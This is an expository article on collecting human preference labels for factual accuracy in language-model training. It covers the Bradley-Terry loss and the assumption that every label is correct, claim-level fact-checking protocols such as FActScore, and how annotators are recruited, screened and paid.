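# Human Preference Labels for Factual Accuracy: Collection, Reliability and the Cost of Experts

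## What a preference label is and why training assumes it is right

A preference label records which of two answers to the same prompt a person judged to be better. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, collect these labels by the tens of thousands. They use them late in training to steer a model that can already write fluent text towards answers people want. The prompt, the two answers and the label together make a preference pair. The person who gives the label is an annotator, who may be a crowdworker recruited from a general pool or an expert chosen for knowledge of the field.

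The format is attractive partly because comparing is easy. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained simulated robots and Atari players on people's choices between video clips a second or two long, and found that in some domains people could compare more easily than they could give scores. Researchers later used preference labels to train language models. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, and *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports a reward dataset of about 33,000 prompts. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, used more than 6,400 annotators for about 40,000 pairs.

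An annotator can compare two clips of a robot just by watching them, but if two biographies differ in a date, reading them is not enough to tell which date is right.

### One pair, from click to training

Suppose a request for a short biography of Glover Teixeira, a mixed martial artist, gets two answers. Answer A is a smooth, well-organised paragraph that says Teixeira became an American citizen on 25 November 2023. Answer B is three flat sentences, one of which gives the date as November 2020. The pair is invented, but *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) found the wrong date in the output of Perplexity, an AI search engine. Wikipedia gives November 2020, and the date in Answer A was still in the future when the paper came out in May 2023.

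An annotator reads both answers and clicks A without looking up the date. The dataset records A as the chosen answer and B as the rejected one. Wang and colleagues encouraged their annotators to check claims on the web, but the preference score has the same form whether or not the annotator searched.

The row then goes into training a reward model, a second model that reads a prompt and an answer and returns one number, the reward. Nobody tells it what the number should be. It has only the comparisons, and the link between the two is a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

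P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Here r_A and r_B are the rewards of the two answers, and the probability depends only on the gap between them. Equal rewards give a probability of one half, and a wide gap gives a probability near 0 or 1. Christiano and colleagues compare this to chess, where the difference between two players' Elo ratings is used to estimate who will win.

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) reports the scores that an open reward model gave three answers about Schrödinger's cat. The correct answer, which says that the cat illustrates quantum superposition, scored 4.48. Changing "superposition" to "entanglement" made the answer wrong but lowered its score only to 4.47. A longer answer with the same error scored 4.66, which is 0.18 higher than the correct answer. If we treat these scores as Bradley-Terry rewards, the formula gives a probability of 1/(1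 + exp(−0.18)), or about 54.5%, that an annotator would pick the long wrong answer over the correct one.

Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices more probable. It does this by reducing a loss, which for each pair is −log P(chosen answer preferred to rejected answer). If an annotator marks the long wrong answer as better, the loss is −ln 0.545, or 0.61, and the update widens that answer's lead in reward. If the annotator marks the correct answer instead, the loss is 0.79 and the update narrows the lead. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences.

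The last stage is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the language model towards answers that score well, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. InstructGPT used 31,000 prompts and no new human labels in this stage. The click on answer A was therefore the only point at which a person could have caught the error in Teixeira's date.

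Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the same pairs and labels but trains the language model directly, without a separate reward model. The reward in the formula becomes a measure of how much more probable an answer is under the language model than under a frozen reference copy (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023, *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*).

### The always-correct assumption

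Both methods use the recorded choice as the training target. The InstructGPT loss depends only on the rewards of the preferred and rejected answers, so it doesn't account for the possibility that the annotator labeled them the wrong way round. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) formally state the assumption that the probability that the label is A equals the probability that A is preferred to B, and they note that developers rely on it "(unconsciously)".

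It is easier to see what the assumption leaves out next to a loss that drops it. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, give each pair a reliability w between 0 and 1. If p is the probability that the true preference points the way the annotator reported, then

P(the label as recorded) = w·p + (1 − w)·(1 − p)

With w = 1 the second term vanishes and ordinary DPO is left. With w = ½ the label carries no information whatever p is, and with w = 0 it means its opposite. **The always-correct assumption is the choice of w = 1 for every pair in the dataset.**

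The choice of w matters most when a label looks least plausible. Suppose the reward model gives the recorded choice a probability of one in a thousand. At w = 1, the loss is 6.9 and the gradient on the reward gap is close to its maximum. At w = 0.9, the loss cannot exceed 2.3, and the gradient is less than a hundredth as large. Standard training uses w = 1, so the labels that the rest of the data most contradict have the largest gradients, which is useful if those labels are correct but harmful if they are mistakes.

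Early work allowed for wrong labels. Christiano and colleagues included a 10% chance that the person answers at random, because people keep making some errors however obvious the better option is. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) points out that they do not explain the 10% figure. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, also warns that a labeller may reward confidence in a wrong answer, but its next section presents the usual Bradley-Terry loss. Liu, Wang and colleagues suggest a practical reason for treating labels as correct, which is that mistakes are hard to find in so much data.

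The Bradley-Terry model is probabilistic, so it allows for variation between annotators, but it treats every label as a legitimate draw from a population with divided preferences. Suppose 70% of annotators choose answer A and 30% choose B. The best-fitting reward gap is ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85 in A's favour. The gap is the same whether the answers are equally accurate and people differ over tone, or B is right and 70% of annotators missed a false date in A.

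Researchers who simulate annotators often distinguish errors on close calls from errors that can affect any label. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for learning from preferences, has one setting that controls how noisy the simulated teacher is on close calls and another that flips the finished label with a fixed probability. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) uses only the first kind of noise, so mislabelling becomes more likely as the two answers get closer in quality. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) similarly gives strong preferences more weight in the loss, on the grounds that annotators err more often on slight ones. That seems right for matters of degree but is much less safe for facts, because an annotator who misses the wrong date in a polished biography can mark the biography "much better" with complete confidence.

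The training procedure can only partly work out for itself which labels are wrong. Luo and colleagues prove that even someone who knew the true gap exactly, and who thought beforehand that a label was equally likely to be flipped or unflipped, would misjudge which it was with probability 1/(1 + exp(gap)), taking the gap as positive. That probability is 45% for a gap of 0.18 and 12% for a gap of 2. Catching every flipped label in a dataset takes gaps that grow with the logarithm of its size. At 40,000 pairs that means a gap of about 10.6, or odds of 40,000 to one on each pair. A tie is also hard to tell from an unreliable label, since both push the probability towards one half. More labels per pair help, and *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) uses them to estimate a reliability score for each annotator. But such estimates are based on how annotators'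 labels relate to one another, so if most annotators get the same date wrong, the one who looked it up appears unreliable.

### Truth, and support by a source

Calling a label wrong requires something to check it against. In the plain sense, an answer is factual if its statements about the world are true, which is how the InstructGPT paper uses the word "truthfulness". It adds that its two measurements, one of made-up information and one on a question set called TruthfulQA, capture only a small part of truthfulness.

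Min and colleagues propose that annotators break an answer into short claims, each with one piece of information, choose a source that readers trust, and count the share of claims that the source supports. They applied this method to biographies, with Wikipedia as the source. The method assumes that nobody could reasonably dispute whether the source supports a claim, that all claims matter equally, and that the source does not contradict itself. *OpenFActScore* (2025) repeats all three assumptions, and the method is still in use. *It's All Training* (2026) has an AI judge mark each claim as supported, contradicted or inconclusive against a Wikipedia article, but inconclusive claims lower the score just as contradicted ones do.

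A claim can be supported but false, or true but unsupported. Min and colleagues found cases of both among 30 claims that their annotators had marked as not supported. One claim was that the 2014 film *Kick* brought Sajid Nadiadwala various awards for a debut director. A sentence in Wikipedia supports this, but the news article cited for that sentence does not, and a Wikipedia table correctly lists only one award. Another claim was that Zamfir Arbore was on the staff of the newspaper *Românul*. Arbore's own Wikipedia page does not mention this, and the annotator marked the claim unsupported, but the page on the newspaper confirms it. Three of the 30 were annotation errors, typically of this sort.

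Annotators cannot consult the truth directly, so in practice they have to judge whether a source supports each claim. The accuracy of a label is therefore relative to the chosen source, and Tian and colleagues note that specialised fields may lack a suitable one. The measure also counts only what an answer claims, so an answer with two safe claims scores higher than one with twenty claims and a single error, even though a reader may prefer the second.

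### Why facts are different from taste

Suppose the annotator had to say which biography of Teixeira has the more pleasant tone. Her label could misreport her preference if she clicked the wrong button or stopped paying attention, but there is nothing beyond her preference for it to match. Liu, Wang and colleagues make this point about preference data in general: there is typically no true label, because people may legitimately differ. In their model, an annotator therefore either flips a coin or is fully committed, and a fully committed annotator's label follows the preferences of the population.

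An annotator can be careful, sincere and in agreement with all her colleagues and still be wrong about the date, because the facts of Teixeira's citizenship don't depend on what annotators believe. Adding annotators gives a better estimate of their beliefs, which is what we want to measure for tone but is only a clue for dates. If three people judge independently and each is right 70% of the time, their majority is right 78% of the time. If each is right only 40% of the time, perhaps because the polished answer is the false one, the majority is right 35% of the time, so paying for more annotators makes the label less accurate.

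An overall label mixes the two kinds of judgment and tends to give accuracy too little weight, as *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) found for overall quality scores. For InstructGPT, the mix was partly deliberate. Its labellers put helpfulness first when they produced training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. A training label that favoured a helpful answer with a false date could therefore be correct under the instructions.

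*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) separates three roles for annotators. In the first, extension, annotators judge as the developers would if they had the time, and a developer who disagrees can overrule them. In the second, evidence, annotators tell the developers something about the world, or about what a community thinks, that the developers have reason to believe even if they first thought otherwise. In the third, authority, a representative group of people decides how the system should behave, and the decision counts because of who made it.

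Factual accuracy falls under the evidence role. Coyne's example is whether a model has a medication dosage right. That question has a factual answer, and developers have no better access to it than annotators do, unless they happen to have the expertise themselves. A developer should therefore select annotators for what they know about dosages, rather than for how well they represent the public, which the authority role would require, or how well they guess what the developer thinks.

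The usual quality checks need care under this role. Coyne treats testing annotators against the developers' own answers as a sign of extension, and for tone or company policy it is. But a test question whose answer comes from a pharmacology reference checks annotators against an independent standard, even if a developer typed it in. Coyne allows for this by saying that developers who want to track an independent standard should pick annotators for their ability to track it. InstructGPT is hard to classify. Its researchers said that they were aligning the model to their own preferences and screened labellers partly for agreement with themselves, yet they asked those labellers for outputs that were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". Of those three qualities, truthfulness is the only one that the researchers and the labellers could all be wrong about together.

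Preference labels also vary in strength as evidence. A label from a pharmacist who checked the dosage should count for more than one from a crowdworker who found the paragraph convincing, but standard training gives both the same weight, w = 1. Coyne recommends acting earlier in the process, by splitting annotation into separate dimensions. Different people can then judge the dosage and the tone, and the two judgments are recorded separately.

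## Choosing what the annotator judges

Coyne's advice to judge accuracy separately from tone leaves open how finely to divide the work. An annotator given the two biographies of Glover Teixeira could pick the better one, rate the accuracy of each, check every claim in both, or correct the false claims. The resulting labels mean different things, and some take far longer to produce than others.

| Task | What it captures | What it misses | Work |
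|---|---|---|---|
| Overall preference | Which answer a reader would rather have | How much accuracy counted in the choice | Reading both answers |
| Accuracy rating for each answer | An impression of accuracy, apart from helpfulness | Which claims are wrong, and how serious they are | Reading, plus as much searching as the annotator chooses to do |
| Check of each claim | Which claims a source supports | Omissions | A search for every claim |
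| Correction | Where an error is and what should replace it | Omissions, and errors whose right answer nobody can find | The claim check, plus finding the right version |

Crowdworkers for *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* earned £0.30 for scoring a pair of outputs overall and £0.60 for checking a pair for errors. Median pay was above £13 an hour, so a typical pair took under a minute and a half to score and under three minutes to check. Checking claims one by one is much slower. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (Niwa, Yamada and colleagues, 2026), professional annotators took about three minutes per claim. The answers averaged 11.3 claims, so checking a pair of answers would take one annotator a little over an hour.

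### One overall preference

The first experiment in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* measured how much accuracy counts toward a single overall score. Crowdworkers judged 900 outputs written by people and by four language models of the time. The prompts asked for news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. One group rated overall quality from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. A separate group marked whether each output had any of ten types of error, including refusing a reasonable request, repetition, irrelevance, misrepresenting the request and factual error.

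The researchers then fitted a Lasso regression of the overall scores on the error marks:

overall score ≈ b − (w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + … + w₁₀e₁₀)

Here e is 1 if the output has that error and 0 if it doesn't, and w is the number of points the error takes off. Lasso penalises large weights, so an error type that adds little to the prediction gets a weight of zero. Six of the ten types had nonzero weights. Refusal had the largest, and factual error had a much smaller one. The four types with zero weight were the rarest, each appearing in under 1% of outputs, so the result doesn't mean that readers are indifferent to harmful content.

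The weight for factual errors may be small because readers do not mind false statements much. They may also not notice them, since the instructions for overall scoring did not mention looking anything up. Another possible reason is that the error marks were noisy, and noise in a predictor tends to pull its weight towards zero. On Gwet's AC1, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect, annotators reached 0.94 for refusals but only 0.64 for factual errors.

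The experiment is now mainly of historical interest, because its models date from 2023 and the weights depend on which errors the models make. *Human Preferences for Constructive Interactions in Language Model Alignment* (2025) reports a more recent regression, in which answers with more reasoning and nuance were more likely to get a user's highest score, though such answers can still be wrong.

Newer tests of accuracy itself compare people's choices with a known or estimated winner. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) used pairs of long factual answers, with one to three wrong names, numbers or dates inserted into one answer of each pair. Three annotators judged the pairs. On average, they chose a tie 18% of the time, and when they chose an answer, they picked the one without the planted errors 77% of the time. Out of every 100 judgments,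 roughly 63 were correct, 18 were ties and 19 favored the less accurate answer.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) has a smaller test with a similar result. Annotators rated the two answers equally good in 39 of 96 pairs. In 41 of the other 57 (72%, 95% confidence interval 59% to 82%), they preferred the answer that an AI judge had scored as more correct. Some of the 16 disagreements could be the AI judge's mistakes. Both tests suggest that overall preferences carry information about accuracy, but far too little to treat each label as a fact check.

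Of the four tasks, only an overall preference records how readers trade one quality against another. In one case from *JudgeProfile* (2026), seven people agreed that one answer was warmer and the other more direct, then split four to three in favour of the direct one. But nobody can tell from a click which qualities the reader weighed, and that is a problem for a factual dataset. Length may have affected the choice, for instance. *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (2026) reports that the preferred answer is the longer one in roughly 59% to 67% of pairs, depending on the dataset.

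### A separate accuracy rating

Asking annotators only about accuracy removes the trade-off, but other qualities of the answer can still affect their ratings. In the 2023 experiment, the researchers sometimes showed annotators an output that the same model had written for a different prompt. Such an output is irrelevant but no more likely to be false, and the instructions said to judge facts regardless of the request. Annotators still marked it as factually wrong more often. The researchers suspect that people form a first impression of an answer and then look for errors that support it. They suggest precise instructions, several examples and a trained, knowledgeable group of annotators as partial remedies.

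Checking for errors also influences the overall score. When annotators checked for errors first, their overall scores correlated more strongly with nearly every error type. Someone who can afford only an overall label could make it more sensitive to accuracy by asking about accuracy first, but the label would then no longer show what readers prefer when nobody has prompted them to look for mistakes.

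A preference calculated from separate ratings of two responses may not match the annotator's direct choice between them. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, compared the two formats for general quality rather than accuracy. They had 33 computer science students judge 720 pairs in both formats, with two students per pair. Agreement between students was similar for ratings and direct choices (weighted kappas of 0.48 and 0.43, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), which goes against the common view that comparing is easier. But a student's ratings gave the same verdict as that student's direct choice only 60% of the time, or 88% if every case with a tie in either format counts as a match. The pairs that students disagreed about most also differed between the formats, so changing the format will not simply resolve the hard cases.

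Dividing a judgment by criterion also may not remove a bias towards length. In tests of AI judges for *REPA* (2025), a Russian dataset with verdicts on separate error types as well as overall, the judges tended to pick the longer answer more often in the separate verdicts than in the overall one.

A single rating is also too coarse for long answers. Min and colleagues found that sentences in ChatGPT's biographies contained an average of 4.4 pieces of information each, and that 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported information. If annotators judge only whether an answer contains a factual error, most long answers will get the same "yes".

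### Checking each claim

The FActScore protocol of Min and colleagues replaces the single rating with many small ones. It runs as follows:

1. Choose the prompts. The researchers picked 183 people with Wikipedia pages, from the famous to the obscure, and asked each model for a biography. They filtered out responses in which the model declined to answer.
2. Split each answer into claims. InstructGPT wrote a draft list and annotators revised it, splitting the draft claims in 18% of cases and merging them in 34%.
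3. Set aside irrelevant claims. A different group of annotators marked these and did not check them.
4. Check the rest against English Wikipedia and mark each as supported or not supported.
5. Compute the share of supported claims.

For an answer y with a set of claims A_y, and a knowledge source C, the score is

f(y) = (1 / |A_y|) · Σ 1[C supports a], summed over every claim a in A_y

The indicator 1[…] equals 1 if the source supports the claim and 0 otherwise. A model's FActScore is the average of f(y) over the prompts it responds to. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and Perplexity 71.5%.

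In step 3, a claim can be irrelevant because it depends on a false one. One biography wrongly said that the singer Ylona Garcia had appeared in a particular television show, so its further claim that this was a television show was true but irrelevant. The protocol describes irrelevant claims as ones to remove, but the published scores match the published label counts only if these claims stay in the denominator. For InstructGPT, 42.3% of the labels were supported, 43.2% not supported, 14.0% irrelevant and 0.5% abstentions. Dividing 42.3 by 99.5, which leaves out only the abstentions, gives the reported 42.5%. Without the irrelevant claims, the score would be about 49%, and Perplexity's would rise from 71.5% to about 85%. Anyone who copies the protocol should choose a denominator and report it. Keeping irrelevant claims penalises padding, but it also counts a mistake twice when a second claim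 depends on it.

The three assumptions behind the formula hold only approximately, even for biographies. Min and colleagues attributed about 70% of the disagreements between annotators to claims whose support was debatable. For example, the title of Wikipedia's article on Gerhard Fischer calls him an inventor, but the metal detector he patented had already existed for decades. Wikipedia also gave conflicting years for Tim Fischer's appointment as an ambassador. Its coverage is incomplete too, and three of 30 unsupported claims about little-known people had support elsewhere on the web.

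Niwa and colleagues drop the remaining assumption, that every claim matters equally. They took 85 questions based on misleading information from Japanese social media, collected two answers to each from a pool of eleven models, and had three annotators judge every claim. If the question is whether calling an ambulance in Japan is free, a claim that it is free is "Main", because it answers the question. A claim that the hospital may charge for treatment is "Sub", and a claim that Japanese fire engines are red is "Irrelevant". Of the 1,913 claims, 25% were Main and 65% were Sub. With equal weights, the score for a typical answer would depend mostly on claims that do not answer the question.

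Their factual labels are also finer than FActScore's. "Refuted" means the evidence contradicts the claim, and "NotEnoughInfo" means there is not enough evidence to decide, whereas FActScore counts both as not supported. A fourth label, "Unevaluable", covers opinions, hypotheticals and statements such as "I cannot provide detailed information". Each factual label also has a date, because the answers to 46% of the questions can change over time.

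Annotators recorded the page and passage behind each verdict so that a second person could review it without repeating the search. All three annotators looked at the same list of up to ten web pages from approved domains, such as government bodies and newspapers. The researchers kept two fact-checking sites off the list so that annotators could not copy their verdicts. This careful checking helps explain why each claim took three minutes. Min and colleagues budgeted $4 a biography at $15 to $25 an hour, which allows less than half a minute per claim.

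The rule for combining the three verdicts is also worth copying. A verdict of Supported or Refuted overrides NotEnoughInfo, even if two annotators chose the latter, because the third found a passage that they missed. If Supported and Refuted conflict, the majority decides.

### Correcting the answer

When a claim was false, Niwa and colleagues asked annotators to mark the shortest span of text that would have to change to make it true. In the Teixeira biography, that span is the date. Replacing it with "November 2020" corrects the biography and creates a preference pair, with the corrected version chosen and the original rejected. The two versions have the same tone and almost the same length, so the date is almost the only difference a reward model can learn from. Pairs like these could have helped the reward model in *RM-Bench*, which deducted only 0.01 for a wrong word about Schrödinger's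 cat. Developers can also generate such pairs automatically by inserting errors into good answers.

Correcting a claim takes more knowledge than checking it. An annotator can mark a dosage as unsupported if the source fails to back it, but to correct it she has to know the right dosage. When the evidence doesn't settle whether a claim is true, as with 29% of the claims in the Japanese dataset, she can only delete the claim or soften it. Her edit may introduce a new mistake, so someone else should check it before it becomes the chosen answer. Correction also yields a ranking only between an answer and its edited version, so choosing between two independently written answers still requires a rule for comparing their errors.

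### From claim labels to a preference label

Suppose answer A has 20 claims, of which 18 are supported and two are false, and answer B has eight claims, all supported. Whether A or B is "more accurate" depends on the rule:

| Rule | A | B | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of claims supported | 90% | 100% | B |
| Number of true claims | 18 | 8 | A |
| F1, if the reader needs 8 facts | 0.95 | 1.00 | B |
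| F1, if the reader needs 20 facts | 0.90 | 0.57 | A |
| True claims minus 5 for each false one | 8 | 8 | Tie |

F1 combines precision (P), the share of an answer's claims that are true, with recall (R), the share of the needed facts that the answer contains: F1 = 2PR/(P + R). *Beyond Precision* (2026) uses all three measures to score long answers against a list of reference facts. In this example, F1 favours B if the reader needs eight facts and A if the reader needs nine, assuming every true claim counts towards the reader's needs until they are met. The last row instead uses the number of true claims a reader would give up to avoid one false claim, with A preferred if that number is below five and B if it is above. The number may be far higher than five for a reader asking about drug interactions, and lower than five for one who wants ideas for a day out.

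The share of supported claims comes closest to what most people mean by accuracy, but a model trained on it alone could learn to say very little. It also hides large differences in how many claims answers make. Min and colleagues found GPT-4 and ChatGPT comparable on this measure, although GPT-4's biographies averaged 61 claims and ChatGPT's 37. They also show a biography of Mary I of England whose claims are supported but which never explains how she got back into the line of succession and became queen. A sensible compromise is to require that an answer address the question before it can be preferred for its share of supported claims. The dataset should keep the claim labels as well as the preferred answer, so the developer can change the rule later without paying for the checks again.

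Annotators need a label for ties. If two answers are equally accurate and annotators have to pick a winner, they will choose on style, and the dataset will record that choice as a preference for accuracy. When two answers are nearly tied, the claim that decides between them needs to be checked again. If A had only one unsupported claim, and annotators made mistakes as often as in the sample that Min and colleagues re-examined, there would be a 10% chance that the two answers were equally accurate.

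Unverifiable claims are common enough to change the result. Among the claims that Niwa and colleagues could evaluate, the supported share is 53% if NotEnoughInfo counts as an error and 79% if those claims are dropped. Counting them as errors lowers the score for true statements about obscure subjects, while dropping them lets a model add claims that nobody can check without hurting its score. The safest rule is to compute the label both ways, keep the pair if the winner is the same, and otherwise search further or record a tie. For example, if A's two bad claims were unverifiable rather than false, B would win if they counted as errors and tie if they were dropped. Opinions can be dropped in either case, since they contain nothing to verify.

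A refusal makes no claims, true or false, so its share of supported claims is 0/0, which is undefined. FActScore excludes refusals, so Min and colleagues recommend reporting a model's abstention rate alongside its score. A preference dataset should mark refusals separately rather than let them win on accuracy by default. A refusal should lose to an answer that gets the main point right, but an honest "I do not know" should beat an answer that gets it wrong, even though readers mark refusals down heavily in overall scores.

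The percentage of an answer's claims that are supported can hide a serious error. An answer that wrongly says Japanese ambulances charge a fee, followed by 19 correct remarks about the emergency services, is 95% supported. The simplest remedy is to compare Main claims first, so that an answer with a false Main claim loses to an answer without one, and to use the other claims only when the Main claims don't decide it. Researchers have also proposed graded weights, as in *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (2025). *MAD-Fact* (2025) has several strong models answer the question and gives more weight to claims that more of them make. This needs no human judgment of importance, but it measures what models usually mention. A false claim may also appear in none of their answers, so someone has to match it to the true claim it replaced in order to weight it.

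A claim that matters little to the question can still cause harm if it is wrong. A wrong dosage in a closing tip, for example, may be only a Sub claim. A medical dataset should therefore mark dangerous errors separately and base the label on them wherever they occur.

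## Recruiting, instructing and paying annotators

After deciding what annotators will judge, the developer must find people who can do the work and give them a reason to do it carefully. The process has nine steps: choosing a pool of annotators, screening them, writing instructions, supplying sources, setting the time, running a pilot, labelling, reviewing the labels and settling disputes.

### The procedure

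A developer can recruit annotators from the general public, require a degree or a job in the field, or rely on its own users. Required credentials are often much broader than the questions. A biology degree is weak evidence that someone can judge a claim about orbital mechanics, but a biologist in a single "STEM" pool may have to judge one.

The screening test should be a small version of the real job, with answers the developer has already verified. In *Cicero* (2018), a system in which crowdworkers argued over answers, the researchers found that filtering workers by their results on known-answer items failed because it did not teach them the rules. They switched to a quiz that explained each concept and gave feedback on every answer, and they dismissed anyone who kept failing. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), a study of people judging arguments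 made by AI models, separated training from selection. Workers first spent a week on 24 practice questions, seeing the correct answer after each. After a second week, the researchers removed the quarter of workers who agreed least with the others, and everyone whose explanations were poor. For factual work, filtering by agreement is riskier than filtering by explanations, because it can remove the one person who looked something up. An explanation at least shows whether the candidate found a source.

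Instructions need worked examples, because annotators can read a word like "truthful" in several ways. Coyne argues that InstructGPT's use of such words left annotators unsure whether to apply company policy, their own standards or the community's. *BeaverTails* (2023), a dataset of safety labels, reports that its researchers and annotators disagreed about how far a harmless answer also had to be correct. A short example can settle such a question. Wang and colleagues ask annotators to compare two answers about who won the Euro 2024 football tournament. One correctly names Spain but gets the date and the city wrong. The other gets the date and city right but names England. Under the guidelines, the first answer is better even though it contains more errors, because the user asked who won.

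Annotators also need sources to check claims against. The developer can allow any web search or, as Niwa and colleagues did, give everyone the same approved pages. Open search covers more questions, but annotators may land on a site that repeats the error. A common mistake is to allow searches without requiring annotators to attach a page or passage to each verdict.

Searching takes far longer than reading, so a time allowance based on how long people take to read two answers will be too short. Some projects also set a minimum time. *Finding Generalizable Evidence by Learning to Convince Q&A Models* (2019) discarded results from workers who were much faster than the rest and took less than a few seconds per question. This removes people who click without reading, but someone who reads both answers slowly and never opens a browser will pass.

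A pilot shows how long the work takes and where the instructions fail. For *BeaverTails*, 70 full-time crowdworkers sent questions to the researchers through a vendor, and the two teams discussed them almost daily for about two months. Agreement on inspected batches rose from 60–70% to 88–92%, and the project required 90% for acceptance. The rise suggests that people had learned the same rules, though they could still have been missing the same errors. Without a pilot, the early labels follow different rules from the later ones. Instructions tend to change even after a pilot, as they did for InstructGPT, so it is worth storing the instruction version with each label.

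During labelling, several people should judge each item separately. A shared chat room is useful for asking what counts as a main claim, but it can undermine this independence. Once someone posts that answer A has the wrong date, the next few annotators may rely on that person's search instead of doing their own. Coyne raises a related objection to a Slack channel that Anthropic's researchers shared with their workers. He thinks it diluted the workers' judgment with the researchers' own, although he grants that it may have been necessary.

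Reviewers then recheck a sample. They should search for some of the answers themselves before they see the labels, because a reviewer who reads only the annotator's explanation may approve a wrong label if the explanation is well written.

When annotators disagree, the developer can take a vote, let them discuss the item or ask an expert. A vote is cheapest, but for factual items, one annotator who cites a passage that settles the matter should outweigh two who don't, as in the rule Niwa and colleagues used. The developer then needs an expert only if nobody has such a passage or the passages conflict.

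### Two early designs

OpenAI's InstructGPT and an Anthropic dataset, both from 2022, took opposite approaches to selecting annotators, but neither made fact-checking a real part of the job.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* describes OpenAI's four-part screen for annotators. Candidates flagged sensitive text, ranked answers, wrote responses to sensitive prompts and reported which topics and cultural groups they could judge. The researchers compared the flags and rankings with their own and set a soft cutoff at 75% agreement. The screen did not specifically test whether candidates could find a source or spot a false statement. There is also no sign that it made the group more uniform, since annotators OpenAI hired from the same vendors without screening agreed with one another 77.3% of the time, compared with 72.6% for the screened group.

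OpenAI's annotators put truthfulness ahead of helpfulness only in the final evaluations. The instructions for those evaluations defined a truthful output as accurate and not misleading. A summary should not add details, and no output should contain "clearly false information about the world". Annotators could still prefer the less truthful output if it was much more helpful, only slightly less truthful and not about a high-stakes subject. The published excerpt of these instructions has no step for looking up claims. People can often recognise a clearly false statement from general knowledge, but not a citizenship date that is wrong by three years.

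In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Anthropic's researchers mostly let annotators interpret helpfulness for themselves. They recruited US workers with a "master" qualification on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where workers earn a fee per task. From the roughly 20 people who had produced about 80% of the data, they kept those whose conversations were sophisticated and varied, conjecturing that people who write well also judge well. They did not filter workers by agreement with researchers, which they later measured at only about 63%. They hoped that diverse data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would make up for lighter checking. But if 20 people produce 80% of the labels, each supplies 4% of the dataset on average, so one person's habits can considerably affect the data.

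The researchers told workers that "lying isn't helpful" and asked them to reward only answers that were both helpful and honest, but did not expect them to do much fact-checking. Workers often preferred answers with web addresses that did not work, an error they could have found with one click. Even so, large models trained on the labels did better on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. This is only a guess, but workers may have recognised familiar falsehoods and missed the ones they would have had to look up.

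### Two recent collections

In *MM-RLHF*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) collected more than 120,000 ranked pairs of answers to questions about images and videos. Over 50 annotators worked for two months. Eight experts periodically checked their work, and weak samples went back for relabelling. Annotators scored each answer for helpfulness, faithfulness and ethics, then ranked the answers and explained the ranking.

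Faithfulness in this dataset means describing the image accurately, so the annotators had the evidence in front of them. Even so, a long question about an image took more than eight minutes on average. The dataset has 9,575 long questions, less than a third of the total. If one person labelled each, the work took almost 1,300 hours, or about 25 hours per annotator.

Zhang and colleagues also had a useful way to handle ties. If all the answers to a question were equally poor, annotators wrote a correct one. If they were all equally good, an annotator put a deliberate error into one of them and so knew exactly what was wrong with the rejected answer, which is rare in preference data.

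Wang and colleagues recruited annotators for HelpSteer3-Preference through two vendors, Scale AI and Translated, which drew people from 77 countries and regions. Science and engineering annotators needed a relevant degree, coding annotators needed experience as software engineers, and multilingual annotators had to be fluent in the language. Three to five people judged each pair of responses on a six-point scale and wrote a sentence or two to justify their choice. They had to find the evidence themselves, and could search for free public sources but could not use AI tools.

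Several of the guidelines are a poor fit for a dataset about facts:

- Factual accuracy comes after overall helpfulness and instruction following in the order of priorities.
- Annotators who consider two answers tied should slightly prefer the shorter one, so some labels record length.
- Each answer's written assessment must leave out the links used for fact-checking, which makes it hard for a reviewer to retrace the search.
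- Annotators skip requests for medical, legal, financial or insurance advice, where a wrong fact can do the most harm.

These are reasonable choices for a general-purpose dataset, but someone who wants factual labels should change them.

The rule for disputes can discard the best label. Scores run from −3 to +3, with negative numbers favouring the first answer. Suppose four annotators compare the biographies of Glover Teixeira. Three prefer the polished one and score the pair −2, −2 and −1, while the fourth finds the false date and gives +3. The procedure keeps the three scores closest to one another, averages them to −1.67 and rounds to −2. The final label favours the biography with the false date, because the procedure dropped the score from the only annotator who found the error. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of filtering also helps explain the dataset's high agreement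 (a weighted kappa of 0.89).

The choice of vendor may also have affected the labels. Scale AI's annotators tended to give clear preferences, while ratings from Translated's annotators clustered around a tie. The researchers suggest that the vendors may have trained their annotators differently, or that the multilingual prompts were easier.

### Paying for care

An annotator who is paid a fixed fee per pair earns the same for a guess as for an hour of searching. A bonus for accuracy can change this. In 2019, *Finding Generalizable Evidence by Learning to Convince Q&A Models* offered one to workers who answered more accurately than the average worker. Two papers from 2025 analyse such bonuses as a contract between a company and an annotator.

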